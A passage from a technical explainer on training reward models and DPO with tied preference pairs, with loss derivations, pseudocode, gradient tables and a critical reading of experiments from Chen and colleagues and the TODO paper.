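where p₁(s) and p₂(s) are the two answers' probabilities of rating s. The final reward is the average rating.

This allows ties. If each answer is equally likely to be rated 6 or 7, they receive equal ratings half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. However, the method does not train on tied pairs, and when one answer is clearly better, it counts equal ratings as a failure.

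Using the most likely rating as the reward, instead of the average, lowered accuracy by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because too many answers then had the same score. Those ties came from the coarse scale and did not mean the answers were equally good.

A second training stage adds labels for individual answers. Bad answers should score 1 to 3, normal ones 4 to 6 and good ones 7 to 9. Unlike a margin, these labels can distinguish two bad answers from two good ones. This stage still trains the model to rank the preferred answer higher when both answers fall in the same range.

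The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, but those models differ in size and training data. When the researchers kept the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and changed only the loss, the gain over Bradley–Terry was 1.1% to 2.1%. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the quality labels raised accuracy on a benchmark of answers that can be checked for correctness from 66.1% to 67.3%, but lowered RewardBench accuracy from 91.3% to 88.9%. The researchers suspect that these labels, which were largely machine-made, introduced noise.

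They also tested a 7-billion-parameter model on role-playing answers, with more careful manual labels. Averaged over four measures, Bradley–Terry scored 63.5, Bradley–Terry with a margin 64.2, the rating distribution 64.3, and the rating distribution with quality labels 65.4. Adding a margin achieved almost all of the gain from predicting a full distribution, and the quality labels added another 1.1 points.

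## DPO objectives with a tie term

DPO has no separate reward model, so it can learn from ties only if the tie model is part of the loss that trains the policy. Chen and colleagues did this with both older statistical models, calling the Rao–Kupper version DPO-RK and the Davidson version DPO-D. A third objective, from *TODO*, has the same formula as DPO-RK under a different name.

### Replacing the preference model

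DPO derives its formula for the margin d from the KL-regularised objective alone, and its loss uses the preference model only to convert d into the probability of a label. The preference model can therefore be replaced without changing the formula for d. Ordinary DPO uses σ(d) as the probability, while Chen and colleagues use the Rao–Kupper or Davidson probabilities of a win and a tie.

*TODO* explains the one restriction, which is that the replacement must depend only on the difference between the two rewards, because the unknown term β log Z(x) cancels only in the difference. Both tie models meet this condition, and so does Glenn and David's model with normal errors. A model of "both are bad" votes does not, because those votes depend on how good each answer is.

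### The two losses

Each training pair has a flag that marks it as clear or tied. Clear pairs list the preferred answer first, so the loss uses only the probabilities of a win and a tie. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded outcome.

With α = log ν, the DPO-RK loss is

clear pair: −log σ(d − α)

tied pair: −log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α) − log(ν² − 1).

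The DPO-D loss is

clear pair: log(1 + exp(−d) + 2ν exp(−d/2))

tied pair: log(1 + exp(−d) + 2ν exp(−d/2)) + d/2 − log 2ν.

In code, either loss is a few lines on top of ordinary DPO:

```
d = beta * ((logp(y1) - ref_logp(y1)) - (logp(y2) - ref_logp(y2)))

DPO-RK:
    a     = log(nu)
    clear = -logsigmoid(d - a)
    tie   = -logsigmoid(d - a) - logsigmoid(-d - a) - log(nu^2 - 1)

DPO-D:
    total = logsumexp(0, -d, log(2*nu) - d/2)
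    clear = total
    tie   = total + d/2 - log(2*nu)

loss = tie if the pair is tied, else clear
```

`logp` is the log-probability of the whole answer, summed over its tokens. Ordinary DPO already needs the same four log-probabilities, so the tie term adds almost no computation. The functions `logsigmoid` and `logsumexp` give the same values as the formulas but avoid overflow when margins are large.

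Swapping the two answers of a tied pair changes the sign of d but leaves both tie losses the same, so the answers can be in either order. The terms log(ν² − 1) and log 2ν are constant when ν is fixed, so they have no effect on training. They would matter if a developer trained ν together with the policy. Without log(ν² − 1), for example, the DPO-RK loss would fall whenever ν moved towards 1, and the threshold would shrink to zero.

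Suppose a pair has a margin of 2. If the pair has a clear preference, its loss is 0.13 under ordinary DPO, 0.34 under DPO-RK with ν = 3, and 0.63 under DPO-D with ν = 1. If it is tied, the loss is 1.40 under DPO-RK and 0.93 under DPO-D. Both tie losses are lowest at a margin of zero, where they equal 0.69.

### How the losses move the margin

The reference policy stays fixed during training, so the gradient of d is β · [∇ log π(y₁|x) − ∇ log π(y₂|x)]. By the chain rule, the gradient of each of these losses is its derivative with respect to d multiplied by the gradient of d, so the methods differ only in that derivative.

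For the Rao–Kupper loss, the derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u). On a clear pair this gives −σ(α − d), which is −(1 − P(win)). A tied pair has a second term of the opposite sign, and the derivative is

σ(α + d) − σ(α − d) = P(win) − P(loss).

For the Davidson loss, differentiating the logarithm on a clear pair gives

−(exp(−d) + ν exp(−d/2)) / (1 + exp(−d) + 2ν exp(−d/2)) = −(P(loss) + P(tie)/2).

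The d/2 in the tie loss adds one half to this. Since the three probabilities add up to one, the derivative on a tied pair is

1/2 − P(loss) − P(tie)/2 = (P(win) − P(loss)) / 2.

A training step moves against the gradient. On clear pairs, both derivatives are negative whatever the margin d, so both methods always increase it. On tied pairs, the derivative has the same sign as d, so both methods shrink the margin toward zero, whatever its sign. Davidson's pull toward zero is half the difference between the predicted chances of a win and a loss, while the Rao–Kupper pull is the whole difference, because a tie counts half as much in Davidson's model.

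The table gives the size of these derivatives at ν = 3 for DPO-RK and ν = 1 for DPO-D. The column for balanced labels gives the size of the derivative for the ordinary DPO loss on a tied pair, averaged over both directions of the label. That derivative is (σ(d) − σ(−d))/2. All figures are calculated from the formulas.

| Margin d | Clear: DPO | Clear: DPO-RK | Clear: DPO-D | Tied: balanced labels | Tied: DPO-RK | Tied: DPO-D |
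|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.38 |

DPO-RK has the strongest pull on ties, almost three times that of DPO-D at a margin of d = 2. Part of this gap comes from a difference in scale, since Davidson's model needs a larger margin to describe the same judge. Its probabilities at d = 3.4 roughly match Rao–Kupper's at d = 2, but the DPO-D pull at d = 3.4 is 0.35, still only about half of DPO-RK's 0.67 at d = 2.

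Chen and colleagues omit the factor β from the printed gradients of both their losses, while *TODO* omits it only for tied pairs. Anyone comparing the two *TODO* formulas at β = 0.1 would overestimate the gradient from ties by a factor of ten. The omission doesn't affect training as long as the software differentiates the loss automatically.

### Ties as a brake

Tied pairs have no effect at the start of training, when every margin is zero. As the clear pairs move the policy, the margins of tied pairs drift away from zero, and the tie term then starts to pull them back.

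For example, one prompt in UltraFeedback, a data set of answers scored by GPT-4, asks what activity Ninette de Valois was involved in professionally. Two answers both say ballet and mention that she was a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet, but one adds "Confidence: 95%". GPT-4 gave both a score of 8.5, and a widely used version of the data lists the one with the confidence statement as preferred. Ordinary DPO would immediately start raising that answer's probability relative to the other, with a weight of one half. If the pair were marked as a tie, it would have no effect on training under DPO-RK or DPO-D unless other pairs made the policy favour or avoid confidence statements.

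*TODO* makes the stronger claim that the tie term lets the policy learn the content and format of both answers at the same time. The gradient does not support this, because it depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. It either pushes one answer up relative to the other or leaves both unchanged. No term in the loss rewards making both answers more likely. A developer who wanted that would have to add one, such as the likelihood term in the Llama 3 recipe, and apply it to both answers.

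Chen and colleagues describe the loss terms for clear pairs and ties as competing, and expect the policy to satisfy both by learning to tell the two kinds of pair apart. If it cannot, and gives every pair the same margin, the clear pairs raise that margin and the ties lower it. With equal numbers of each in the data, these effects balance at a margin of 1.27 in DPO-RK (ν = 3) and 2.20 in DPO-D (ν = 1). If the ties instead had forced labels that favoured the same kind of answer as the clear pairs, ordinary DPO would have no such balance point, and the margin would keep growing as long as training continued.

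### The Davidson tie term as balanced labels

At ν = 1, the value that Chen and colleagues use, the Davidson formulas simplify. The sum 1 + exp(−d) + 2 exp(−d/2) is the square of 1 + exp(−d/2), so the DPO-D loss becomes

clear pair: −2 log σ(d/2)

tied pair: −log σ(d/2) − log σ(−d/2) − log 2.

Apart from the constant log 2, the tie loss is the ordinary DPO loss at half the margin, summed over both orderings of the pair. The clear-pair loss is twice the ordinary DPO loss at half the margin. Because the margin d is proportional to β, halving it is the same as halving β.

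DPO-D with ν = 1 therefore has exactly the same objective as ordinary DPO at β/2 on a data set in which every clear pair appears twice with the same label and every tied pair appears once in each direction. Entering each pair once, and choosing a new random direction for a tie each time it comes up, halves the loss on average. This makes little difference with an optimiser that rescales gradients by their recent size, such as RMSProp, which Chen and colleagues used.

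The earlier example of a judge who compares each pair twice and records a tie when the verdicts conflict shows why this works. A clear label represents two votes for the same answer, and a tie represents one vote for each answer. Training DPO-D on the combined labels amounts to training ordinary DPO on the separate votes.

This affects how to read experiments that compare DPO-D with DPO. At equal β the two methods differ in how strongly they penalise departures from the reference policy, even on data without ties. Chen and colleagues largely avoid this problem by trying many values of β and comparing the resulting curves. But when they gave tied pairs to ordinary DPO in their translation experiments, they forced a choice by labelling the translation that scored slightly higher on an automatic metric as the winner. Any advantage of DPO-D over that baseline comes from replacing forced labels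 with balanced ones, since that is the tie term's only effect at ν = 1.

For other values of ν the match is not exact, but the Davidson tie loss has the same general shape. It is lowest at a margin of zero and rises almost linearly at large margins.

### DPO-RK as DPO with an offset

On clear pairs, the DPO-RK loss −log σ(d − α) is the ordinary DPO loss with a constant α subtracted from the margin d. Offset DPO (ODPO) has the same form, but its offset depends on how much better the preferred answer scored. Chen and colleagues point out that ODPO with a fixed offset matches DPO-RK on clear pairs. Using DPO-RK on data without ties is therefore the same as running DPO with a fixed offset.

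The offset makes the policy move further to achieve the same loss. Ordinary DPO reaches a loss of 0.13 at a margin of 2, and DPO-RK with ν = 3 reaches it at 3.10. At β = 0.5, these margins correspond to gaps between the log-ratios of 4 and 6.2. The offset on clear pairs therefore increases the distance from the reference policy, while the tied pairs reduce it. The formulas alone do not determine which effect is larger in a real run, but Chen and colleagues found that DPO-RK with ties generally stayed closer to the reference than DPO on clear pairs did.

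Chen and colleagues say that ODPO does not extend to ties. As published it has no term for them, but the DPO-RK tie loss shows a simple way to add one. Leaving out the constant, it is

−log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α),

which is the offset loss for a win by the first answer plus the offset loss for a win by the second. DPO-RK is thus offset DPO with each clear pair entered once and each tied pair entered in both directions.

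The table's pull of 0.38 for balanced labels is an average over the two directions. A developer who entered the tie twice, once in each direction at full weight, would get 0.76, slightly more than the 0.67 of DPO-RK. Whether DPO-RK pulls harder than balanced labels therefore depends on how the developer counts the pairs. The methods still differ in their offset on clear pairs.

*TODO* suggests a tie version of ODPO that replaces α in the tie loss with the score-based offset Δ. Taken literally, this fails for exact ties if Δ approaches zero as the two scores become equal. The factor exp(2Δ) − 1, which corresponds to ν² − 1, is then also zero, so the model gives the tie zero probability and the loss is infinite. Using a fixed threshold for tied pairs and score-based offsets only for pairs with a clear preference would avoid this.

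### TODO and DPO-RK

TODO stands for Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization. The paper builds it on what it calls the Tie-rank Oriented Bradley–Terry model, which it describes as inspired by Rao and Kupper. For a clear pair the loss is −log σ(d − α), as in DPO-RK. For a tied pair it is

−log[ (exp(2α) − 1) / ((1 + exp(d + α)) · (1 + exp(−d + α))) ].

The first factor in the denominator is 1/σ(−d − α) and the second is 1/σ(d − α), while exp(2α) is ν². Substituting these gives the DPO-RK tie loss exactly. The underlying model is the Rao–Kupper model with the tie parameter written as φ instead of ν.

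Chen and colleagues posted their preprint in September 2024, and the *TODO* preprint followed in November. *TODO* appeared at ICLR in 2025, and Chen and colleagues' paper at NeurIPS later that year. *TODO* lists Davidson's model as a possible extension whose effectiveness had not yet been explored, although the DPO-D experiments were already public.

TODO and DPO-RK use the same loss, but their experiments differ in settings and data. *TODO* reports α = 0.5 (ν = 1.65) for its main experiments, while Chen and colleagues use α = log 3 = 1.10 for DPO-RK. At a margin of 2, the smaller threshold reduces the push on a clear pair from 0.29 to 0.18 and raises the pull on a tied pair from 0.67 to 0.74. Most of the tied pairs in the *TODO* experiments are answers with identical GPT-4 scores, and the rest are pairs that people on Chatbot Arena judged to be ties. In the first version of their paper,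 Chen and colleagues built ties from answers that an automatic metric or a DPO model scored almost equally.

### Choosing ν

The two groups chose the tie parameter in different ways. Chen and colleagues based ν on their assumption about the judge and report that this worked well without tuning. They expect a value that better fits the real judge would improve results, but finding one would require a search over values or data on how often the judge calls ties.

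*TODO* instead chooses α by limiting the loss at the start of training to at most 1.0 on clear pairs and 1.5 on tied pairs. At a margin of zero, the clear-pair loss is log(1 + exp(α)), which stays within its limit if α is at most 0.54. The tied-pair loss is −log((ν − 1)/(ν + 1)), which stays within its limit if α is at least 0.45. The chosen value of 0.5 lies between these bounds.

The lower limit has little justification. The starting loss on a tied pair is large at small α only because of the constant log(ν² − 1), which has no effect on training. *TODO* argues that α must not be too close to zero because the weight of tied data is proportional to exp(2α), but that factor is part of the same constant. The gradient that pulls a tied pair's margin toward zero becomes slightly stronger as α falls. Raising ν weakens this gradient in both DPO-RK and DPO-D because a wider threshold makes a tie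 compatible with a larger margin.

The paper's argument against a large α, that it causes vanishing gradients, has a similar problem. The argument relies on the slope of σ, which is small when its input is far from zero, but the loss contains log σ. On a clear pair, the slope of log σ is σ(α − d), which rises towards 1 as α grows.

Large values of α caused problems in practice. *TODO* reports tests of five values on Mistral-7B, with and without ties in the training data.

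| α | ν | Tie rate for equal answers | Outcome of the four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 5% | all trained |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 10% | all trained |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 24% | all trained |
| 0.8 | 2.23 | 38% | one of two without ties diverged |
| 1.2 | 3.32 | 54% | both without ties and one of two with ties diverged |

A large offset more likely causes divergence by keeping the gradient on clear pairs strong for too long than by making gradients vanish. That would explain why the runs with ties were more stable, since the gradient on tied pairs counteracts the one on clear pairs. The evidence is thin because each setting was run only once. Chen and colleagues used a value close to the largest one here and do not report divergence, but all their DPO-RK runs included ties, and their models, data and other settings were different.

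Between α = 0.1 and α = 0.5, accuracy on clear test pairs varied by less than one point on each data set. With the 1,500 test pairs used for UltraFeedback, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. At α = 0.1 the model predicts ties in at most 5% of comparisons, yet ties made up 17% or 20% of the training data in half of these runs. The loss therefore seems to work about equally well in this range whether or not it predicts a realistic number of ties, which makes it hard to treat α as a description of the judge. *TODO* appears to use α = 0.1 in its comparison with other methods such as KTO and SimPO, because the scores there match the α = 0.1 runs and not the α = 0.5 ones.

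### How β changes the threshold

The threshold α is in units of reward, and in DPO one unit of reward corresponds to 1/β units of log-ratio. With ν = 3, a clear pair reaches the threshold when its two log-ratios differ by (log 3)/β. At β = 1 the gap is 1.1, which means the policy has tripled the preferred answer's probability relative to the other. At β = 0.1 the gap is 11, and the relative probability has to rise by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Over a 100-token answer, this averages 0.11 per token, which is achievable but requires the policy to change much more than at β = 1.

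Chen and colleagues kept ν fixed while varying β. In their summarisation experiments, β for DPO-RK ranged from 0.04 to 0.7, so the threshold ranged from a gap of about 27 down to 1.6.

In principle, ν should stay fixed when β changes, because ν describes how the judge responds to a difference in quality, while β describes how far the developer will let the policy move to gain reward. But this assumes that training continues until the policy fits the labels. In a short run, many margins may still be far below the threshold when training stops, especially at a small β.

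A small β also weakens the effect of ties relative to clear pairs. If the log-ratios of two answers differ by 2, then at β = 1 the margin is 2, and DPO-RK pulls on a tied pair 2.3 times as strongly as it pushes on a clear one. At β = 0.1 the margin is 0.2, and the pull is about a tenth of the push. The push shrinks roughly in proportion to β, but when the margin is near zero the pull shrinks in proportion to β², because β scales both the margin and the gradient.

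Changing ν does little to correct this. Reducing α from 1.10 to 0.11 at β = 0.1 would restore the threshold to a gap of 1.1, but it would strengthen the pull on that tied pair only from 0.07 to 0.10, before multiplying by β. A separate weight on the tie term would correct the problem more directly. Neither DPO-RK nor TODO includes one, so developers mainly control the influence of ties through the number of tied pairs in the data.

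## The implicit reward on tied and clear pairs

The tie losses pull the margin of every tied training pair towards zero. A policy can learn this for pairs it has seen and still favour one of two equally good answers to a new prompt, so measuring the implicit reward on new pairs is a more useful test. Chen and colleagues did this for translations from Chinese into English. Their results are easier to interpret when compared with the margin of a perfectly trained model.

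### The ideal margin

Let γ be the true probability that a judge prefers the first answer. Over many labels on the same pair, the average DPO loss is −γ log σ(d) − (1 − γ) log σ(−d). As with the reward model trained on coin flips, this is smallest when σ(d) = γ, so the ideal margin is the log-odds of the true preference:

d* = log(γ / (1 − γ)).

If 90% of judgements favour the first answer, d* is log 9, or 2.20. If the judgements split evenly, d* is log 1, which is zero.

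Replacing d* with its definition in terms of the policy, dividing by β and taking exponentials gives the ideal policy's preference between the two answers:

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · (γ / (1 − γ))^(1/β).

On a tie the last factor is 1, so the ideal policy keeps the reference policy's ratio rather than making the two answers equally likely. If the reference policy is four times as likely to write one of two equally good translations as the other, the ideal policy is too.

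For the pair with a 90% preference, the last factor is 81 at β = 0.5 and about 3.5 billion at β = 0.1. The margin is 2.20 in both cases, because its definition multiplies the log-ratios by β. The first version of the paper, from September 2024, has the correct formula for the ratio but gives the ideal margin as β log(γ / (1 − γ)). The extra β is a mistake, and a proof in the paper's appendix leaves it out. It makes no difference for ties, where the log-odds are zero, but for the 90% preference at β = 0.1 it would give an ideal margin of 0.22 instead of 2.20.

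The same appendix derives the ideal margin for the Davidson loss as log(P(win)/P(loss)), or equivalently 2 log(2ν · P(win)/P(tie)). The ideal margin for Rao–Kupper is α + log(P(win)/(1 − P(win))), which follows from that model's formula for the probability of a win. Both margins are zero when the two answers are equally good and the judge's ν matches the one in the loss.

These formulas assume many labels per pair, but the translation data has only one, from the automatic metric BLEURT. BLEURT always gives the same member of a clear pair the higher score, so γ is 1 and the ideal margin is infinite. Even in a tied pair, one translation scores slightly higher, and ordinary DPO treats it as the winner. Chen and colleagues assume that γ is 0.5 for ties, which is reasonable if the policy cannot predict from the text which translation scores slightly higher, because the labels are then effectively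 random for the policy.

### Margins on new translation pairs

The test set has 3,980 clear pairs and 3,980 tied pairs. A clear pair contains the best- and worst-scoring translations sampled for a sentence, and a tied pair contains the two different translations with the closest scores. Chen and colleagues trained ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone and on clear pairs plus ties with forced winners. They compared these models with DPO-RK and DPO-D, both trained on clear pairs plus ties. The table gives the mean margin and its standard deviation.

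| Training | Clear, β = 0.1 | Clear, β = 0.5 | Clear, β = 1.0 | Tied, β = 0.1 | Tied, β = 0.5 | Tied, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 9.5 ± 13.2 | 10.0 ± 11.1 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 0.6 ± 9.4 | 0.4 ± 7.9 |
| DPO, forced ties added | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 2.3 ± 3.2 | 2.5 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 0.3 ± 3.2 | 0.2 ± 2.7 |
| DPO-RK, ties added | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 2.8 ± 3.3 | 3.0 ± 3.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 0.0 ± 1.4 | 0.0 ± 1.7 |
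| DPO-D, ties added | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 4.8 ± 6.1 | 4.9 ± 6.3 | 0.0 ± 2.0 | 0.1 ± 2.3 | 0.0 ± 2.4 |

We can learn little from the mean margins on tied pairs. Suppose a model strongly prefers longer translations. If the longer translation has the slightly higher BLEURT score in half the ties, the model will have large positive margins on those and large negative margins on the rest, and the average will be close to zero.

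The spread is more informative. On pairs of translations with the same score, such as "The talks will resume on Monday" and "Talks are to restart on Monday", the margin has a standard deviation of 9.4 for ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs at β = 0.5. A margin of that size corresponds to a win probability above 99.99%, and it means that training changed the relative probability of the two translations by a factor of exp(9.4/0.5), or about 150 million. For DPO-RK, the standard deviation is 1.4 and the factor is 16.

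Ordinary DPO is therefore often confident about pairs that are equal by construction. Its training doesn't discourage this, because every training pair had a winner. The policy could be detecting real differences that BLEURT misses, but it learned its preferences from BLEURT scores, so it more likely favors features that happened to correlate with high scores.

The mean margins on clear pairs barely depend on β. For DPO-RK, they go from 2.9 to 3.0 as β rises tenfold, while the gap between log-ratios falls from 29 to 3. This fits the correct formula for the ideal margin, which contains no β. Under the misprinted formula, the margin would be expected to grow tenfold.

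DPO-D's margins on clear pairs are 60% to 70% larger than DPO-RK's. The two models' rewards are in different units, which alone would produce a gap of about that size.

The comparison at β = 0.1 exaggerates the benefit of ties. In that run, ordinary DPO had learned to write long, repetitive translations that BLEURT overrates, so it does not represent DPO's normal behavior. The DPO runs at β = 0.5 and 1.0 did not have this problem, and their spread on ties was still about five to seven times that of DPO-RK. All the results come from a single random seed.

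### Telling ties from wins

Chen and colleagues also used the margins to label each test pair as a win or a tie, whichever was more likely under the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model. With their values of ν, a pair counts as a tie if its margin is within 0.85 of zero under the Rao–Kupper model, or within 1.39 under the Davidson model. The table shows the accuracy at β = 0.1.

| Rule | Training | Overall | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
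|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | DPO, clear pairs only | 60.1% | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| Rao–Kupper | DPO, forced ties added | 67.0% | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Rao–Kupper | DPO-RK, ties added | 73.1% | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| Davidson | DPO, clear pairs only | 65.3% | 84.4% | 46.3% |
| Davidson | DPO, forced ties added | 71.0% | 59.1% | 82.8% |
| Davidson | DPO-D, ties added | 73.8% | 79.6% | 67.9% |

Half the test pairs are ties, so calling every pair a tie would score 50%. Ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs scores only 10 to 15 points higher, and at β = 1.0 it scores 50.1% under the Rao–Kupper rule.

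Much of the improvement on ties comes from the data rather than the new loss. Under the Rao–Kupper rule, adding forced ties to ordinary DPO's training data raises accuracy on tied pairs by 29 points, and switching to DPO-RK adds about 10 more. Under Davidson's rule, ordinary DPO with forced ties recognises more ties than DPO-D does, but it also misses many more clear pairs.

The test partly measures the scale of the margins. Doubling every margin would leave the order of the pairs unchanged but move many ties past the cutoff. For the same ordinary DPO model trained on clear pairs, raising the cutoff from 0.85 to 1.39 lowers the score on clear pairs by 2.7 points and raises the score on ties by 13.2. A still higher cutoff would probably improve the total further. A fairer comparison, which Chen and colleagues do not report, would choose the best cutoff for each model on separate data.

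Scale may also explain why accuracy falls as β rises. DPO-RK's accuracy drops from 73.1% at β = 0.1 to 58.5% at β = 1.0. Nearly all of the drop is on ties, whose margins spread a little further beyond a fixed cutoff. Accuracy on clear pairs hardly changes (74.5% against 73.4%), although Chen and colleagues suggest that the overall drop occurs because strong regularisation makes it harder for the policy to rank answers.

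The accuracy figures also qualify Chen and colleagues' claim that DPO trained on clear pairs overwhelmingly gives tied pairs win probabilities near 0 or 1. At β = 0.1, the model labelled 46.3% of tied pairs correctly under Davidson's rule, so almost half had margins within 1.39 of zero, or win probabilities between 20% and 80%. The standard deviation of 13.2 must come largely from extreme margins on the other tied pairs. The claim better fits the model trained at β = 1.0, which had only 22.6% of ties in that range.

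### What happens during training

Chen and colleagues tracked ordinary DPO during training at β = 0.7. With clear pairs only, the margins rose throughout the run and the loss fell. The weight σ(−d), which sets how strongly each pair moves the policy, levelled off after about 500 batches of four pairs.

When ties with forced winners were added, the margins on clear pairs still rose, but much less than without them. The average margin on tied pairs hardly moved, the loss on those pairs went up, and the weights stayed high.

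Chen and colleagues take the flat average margin on ties as support for an ideal margin of zero, but the rising loss on ties suggests that individual margins were moving away from zero in both directions, as they did on the test pairs. If every tied pair had stayed at zero, the loss would have stayed at 0.69. If half the ties had a margin of +3 and half had −3, the average margin would still be zero, but the losses would be 0.05 and 3.05, which average 1.55.

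The high weights have a similar explanation. In the same example, the weights are 0.05 on the pairs at +3 and 0.95 on those at −3, so they average one half, as they did at the start. If the winner of a tie is unpredictable, the average weight will stay near one half however long training continues. Chen and colleagues instead describe the weights as staying high while the model searches for a better policy.

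This may also be why ordinary DPO with forced ties leaves a wider spread than DPO-RK. Unlike the tie loss, forced labels keep pushing tied pairs in arbitrary directions.

### Lost signal or better calibration

Adding ties reduces the average margin on clear pairs by 44% to 76%, depending on the method and β. This could mean that the policy has become worse at telling good translations from bad ones, or that the original margins were too large and the smaller ones better match how often the policy is right.

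One way to separate these is to divide the mean margin on clear pairs by the spread on ties, which removes the units. At β = 1.0 the ratio is 1.3 for DPO trained on clear pairs, 1.8 for DPO-RK and 2.0 for DPO-D. At β = 0.5 it is 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1. The tie losses shrink the margins on ties more than those on clear pairs, so the two kinds of pair are further apart relative to the noise. Ordinary DPO with forced ties has ratios of 0.9 at β = 1.0 and 0.7 at β = 0.5, both lower than DPO without them, which looks more like a real loss of signal.

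The original margins are also probably too large. A margin of 10, the average on clear pairs at β = 1.0, corresponds to one mistake in about 22,000 pairs. But in Chen and colleagues' plot for β = 0.1, DPO trained on clear pairs judges new clear pairs confidently in both directions, so some of its confident choices were wrong. For a model that picks BLEURT's winner 95% of the time and is equally sure of every choice, the margin that matches its accuracy is only 2.9.

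The tie losses reduce accuracy on clear pairs at the fixed cutoffs. At β = 0.1, DPO-RK identifies 74.5% of clear pairs as wins, compared with 87.1% for ordinary DPO under the same rule. The policy may still rank the missed pairs correctly, with margins too small to count as wins, or it may have lost information because their margins changed sign. The paper does not report the share of clear pairs with a positive margin, which would show which explanation is right.

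A direct test of calibration would group new pairs by predicted probability. If DPO-RK is calibrated, about 70% of the pairs it gives a 70% chance of a win should be wins. The test set would need pairs with moderate differences in quality as well as the closest and most extreme ones, because a model could pass the present test by producing only two sizes of margin. Several human judgements per pair would improve the test further, because researchers could then compare each margin with the log-odds of the votes.

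A third possible cause of smaller margins is that the model relies less on spurious features. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post, argues that ties with balanced labels have this effect. For example, if part of the margin on a clear pair came from length, removing it would make the margin smaller and the ranking more reliable. Testing on pairs in which the better translation is shorter would show whether this had happened.

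## Drift from the reference policy

The smaller margins on translation pairs suggest that training with ties keeps the policy closer to its reference. Because a margin covers only two answers, Chen and colleagues also measured KL divergence, which covers everything the policy writes. They trained each method at many values of β and plotted task performance against KL. Comparing these curves is fairer than comparing single runs, because any method can reduce drift by raising β, though this often lowers performance.

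Chen and colleagues report that adding ties to ordinary DPO lowers both KL and task performance. With DPO-RK and DPO-D, they find that KL falls while performance stays about the same as that of ordinary DPO on clear pairs. They repeat both claims in the 2025 NeurIPS version. The figures below come from the tables in the first version, from September 2024.

### Choosing the clear and tied pairs

For translation into English, the starting point was BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a 7-billion-parameter multilingual language model. For Chinese, the reference policy was a copy fine-tuned on older translation test sets. For French, it was the unmodified model, because further fine-tuning made the output repetitive.

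The researchers sampled 32 translations of each source sentence. They then chose a clear pair (the best and worst BLEURT scores) and a tied pair (the closest scores), as they had for the test set. Since 32 translations make 496 possible pairs, the closest two usually have almost identical scores, but both can be good or both bad because tied pairs are chosen only by the difference in score. This gave about 16,000 clear and tied pairs for Chinese and about 800 for French. Chen and colleagues' NeurIPS slides describe choosing from 8 samples instead, which make only 28 possible pairs, so the later curves may use different data.

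The summarisation task used Pythia-2.8B and TL;DR, a data set of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. People had picked a winner in every pair, so Chen and colleagues had to create ties. They trained a DPO model on all the pairs at β = 0.1, then relabelled the pair with the smallest reward margin for each post as a tie. This produced about 14,000 ties, or 15.3% of the data. For ordinary DPO, "adding ties" here means training on the original data set, and the clear-pair version is trained without the relabelled pairs.

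The summarization ties are less convincing than the translation ties. Every post contributes a tie, even if its summaries all differ in quality, and a small margin shows only that a 2.8-billion-parameter model gave two summaries similar scores. The paper says it selected these pairs by "minimal reward margin" but the translation pairs by "minimum absolute" difference. If the researchers kept the sign of the margin for summarization, they selected the pairs on which the model's scores most contradicted the human choice.

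At β = 0.3, reversing the labels on these pairs made little difference, as one would expect for ties. Ordinary DPO won 58.6% of comparisons with the original winners and 60.9% with the winners reversed, a difference of 6 summaries out of 256.

### What the two axes measure

The researchers estimated KL by averaging the log-ratios of whole answers over 256 samples from the trained policy on test prompts. For a 30-token translation, a KL of 29 means that the trained policy makes each token about 2.6 times as likely as the reference policy does, on a geometric average. A KL of 12 means about 1.5 times as likely. Differences accumulate over tokens, so a policy that starts writing longer answers can have a large KL just because of their length.

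BLEURT measured translation performance. For summaries, PairRM, a reward model that compares two answers, compared each model's output with 256 human-written summaries. PairRM's scores were slightly higher than GPT-4's in all eight settings where the researchers compared the two, by 0.4 to 5.1 points, but the rankings were mostly the same. The scored outputs came from beam search or greedy decoding, which look for highly probable text, so the two axes describe different outputs from the same model.

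Each point on the curves is one training run, and the curves are visibly noisy. KL should fall as β rises, but for DPO-D on Chinese it goes from 17.0 to 20.2, 26.9 and then 15.0 as β rises from 0.4 to 0.7.

### Translation curves

Each cell gives KL and then the BLEURT score. The reference policy scores 61.6 on Chinese.

| β, Chinese | DPO, clear pairs only | DPO, forced ties added | DPO-RK, ties added | DPO-D, ties added |
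|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 174.1 / 67.7 | 51.3 / 66.0 | 48.6 / 66.9 | not listed |
| 0.3 | 62.9 / 66.4 | 26.2 / 66.6 | 20.2 / 67.1 | 38.6 / 66.5 |
| 0.5 | 51.0 / 66.5 | 15.5 / 66.4 | 11.7 / 67.1 | 20.2 / 67.1 |
| 0.7 | 44.1 / 66.7 | 13.3 / 66.4 | 8.0 / 66.7 | 15.0 / 67.1 |
| 1.5 | 29.6 / 67.1 | not listed | not listed | not listed |

The model that scored 67.7 in the first row had learned to write long, repetitive translations. Its output was three times as long as the human translations, and its score on COMET, another automatic metric, was lower than the reference policy's (70.2 against 77.9). Without that run, the best score for ordinary DPO on clear pairs is 67.1, and forced ties lower it to 66.6. DPO-RK and DPO-D also reach 67.1, at KL values as low as 11.7 and 13.3.

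At the same β, forced ties reduced the KL of ordinary DPO by 47% to 71% on Chinese. The results were much less regular on French, where the reference policy scores 74.8.

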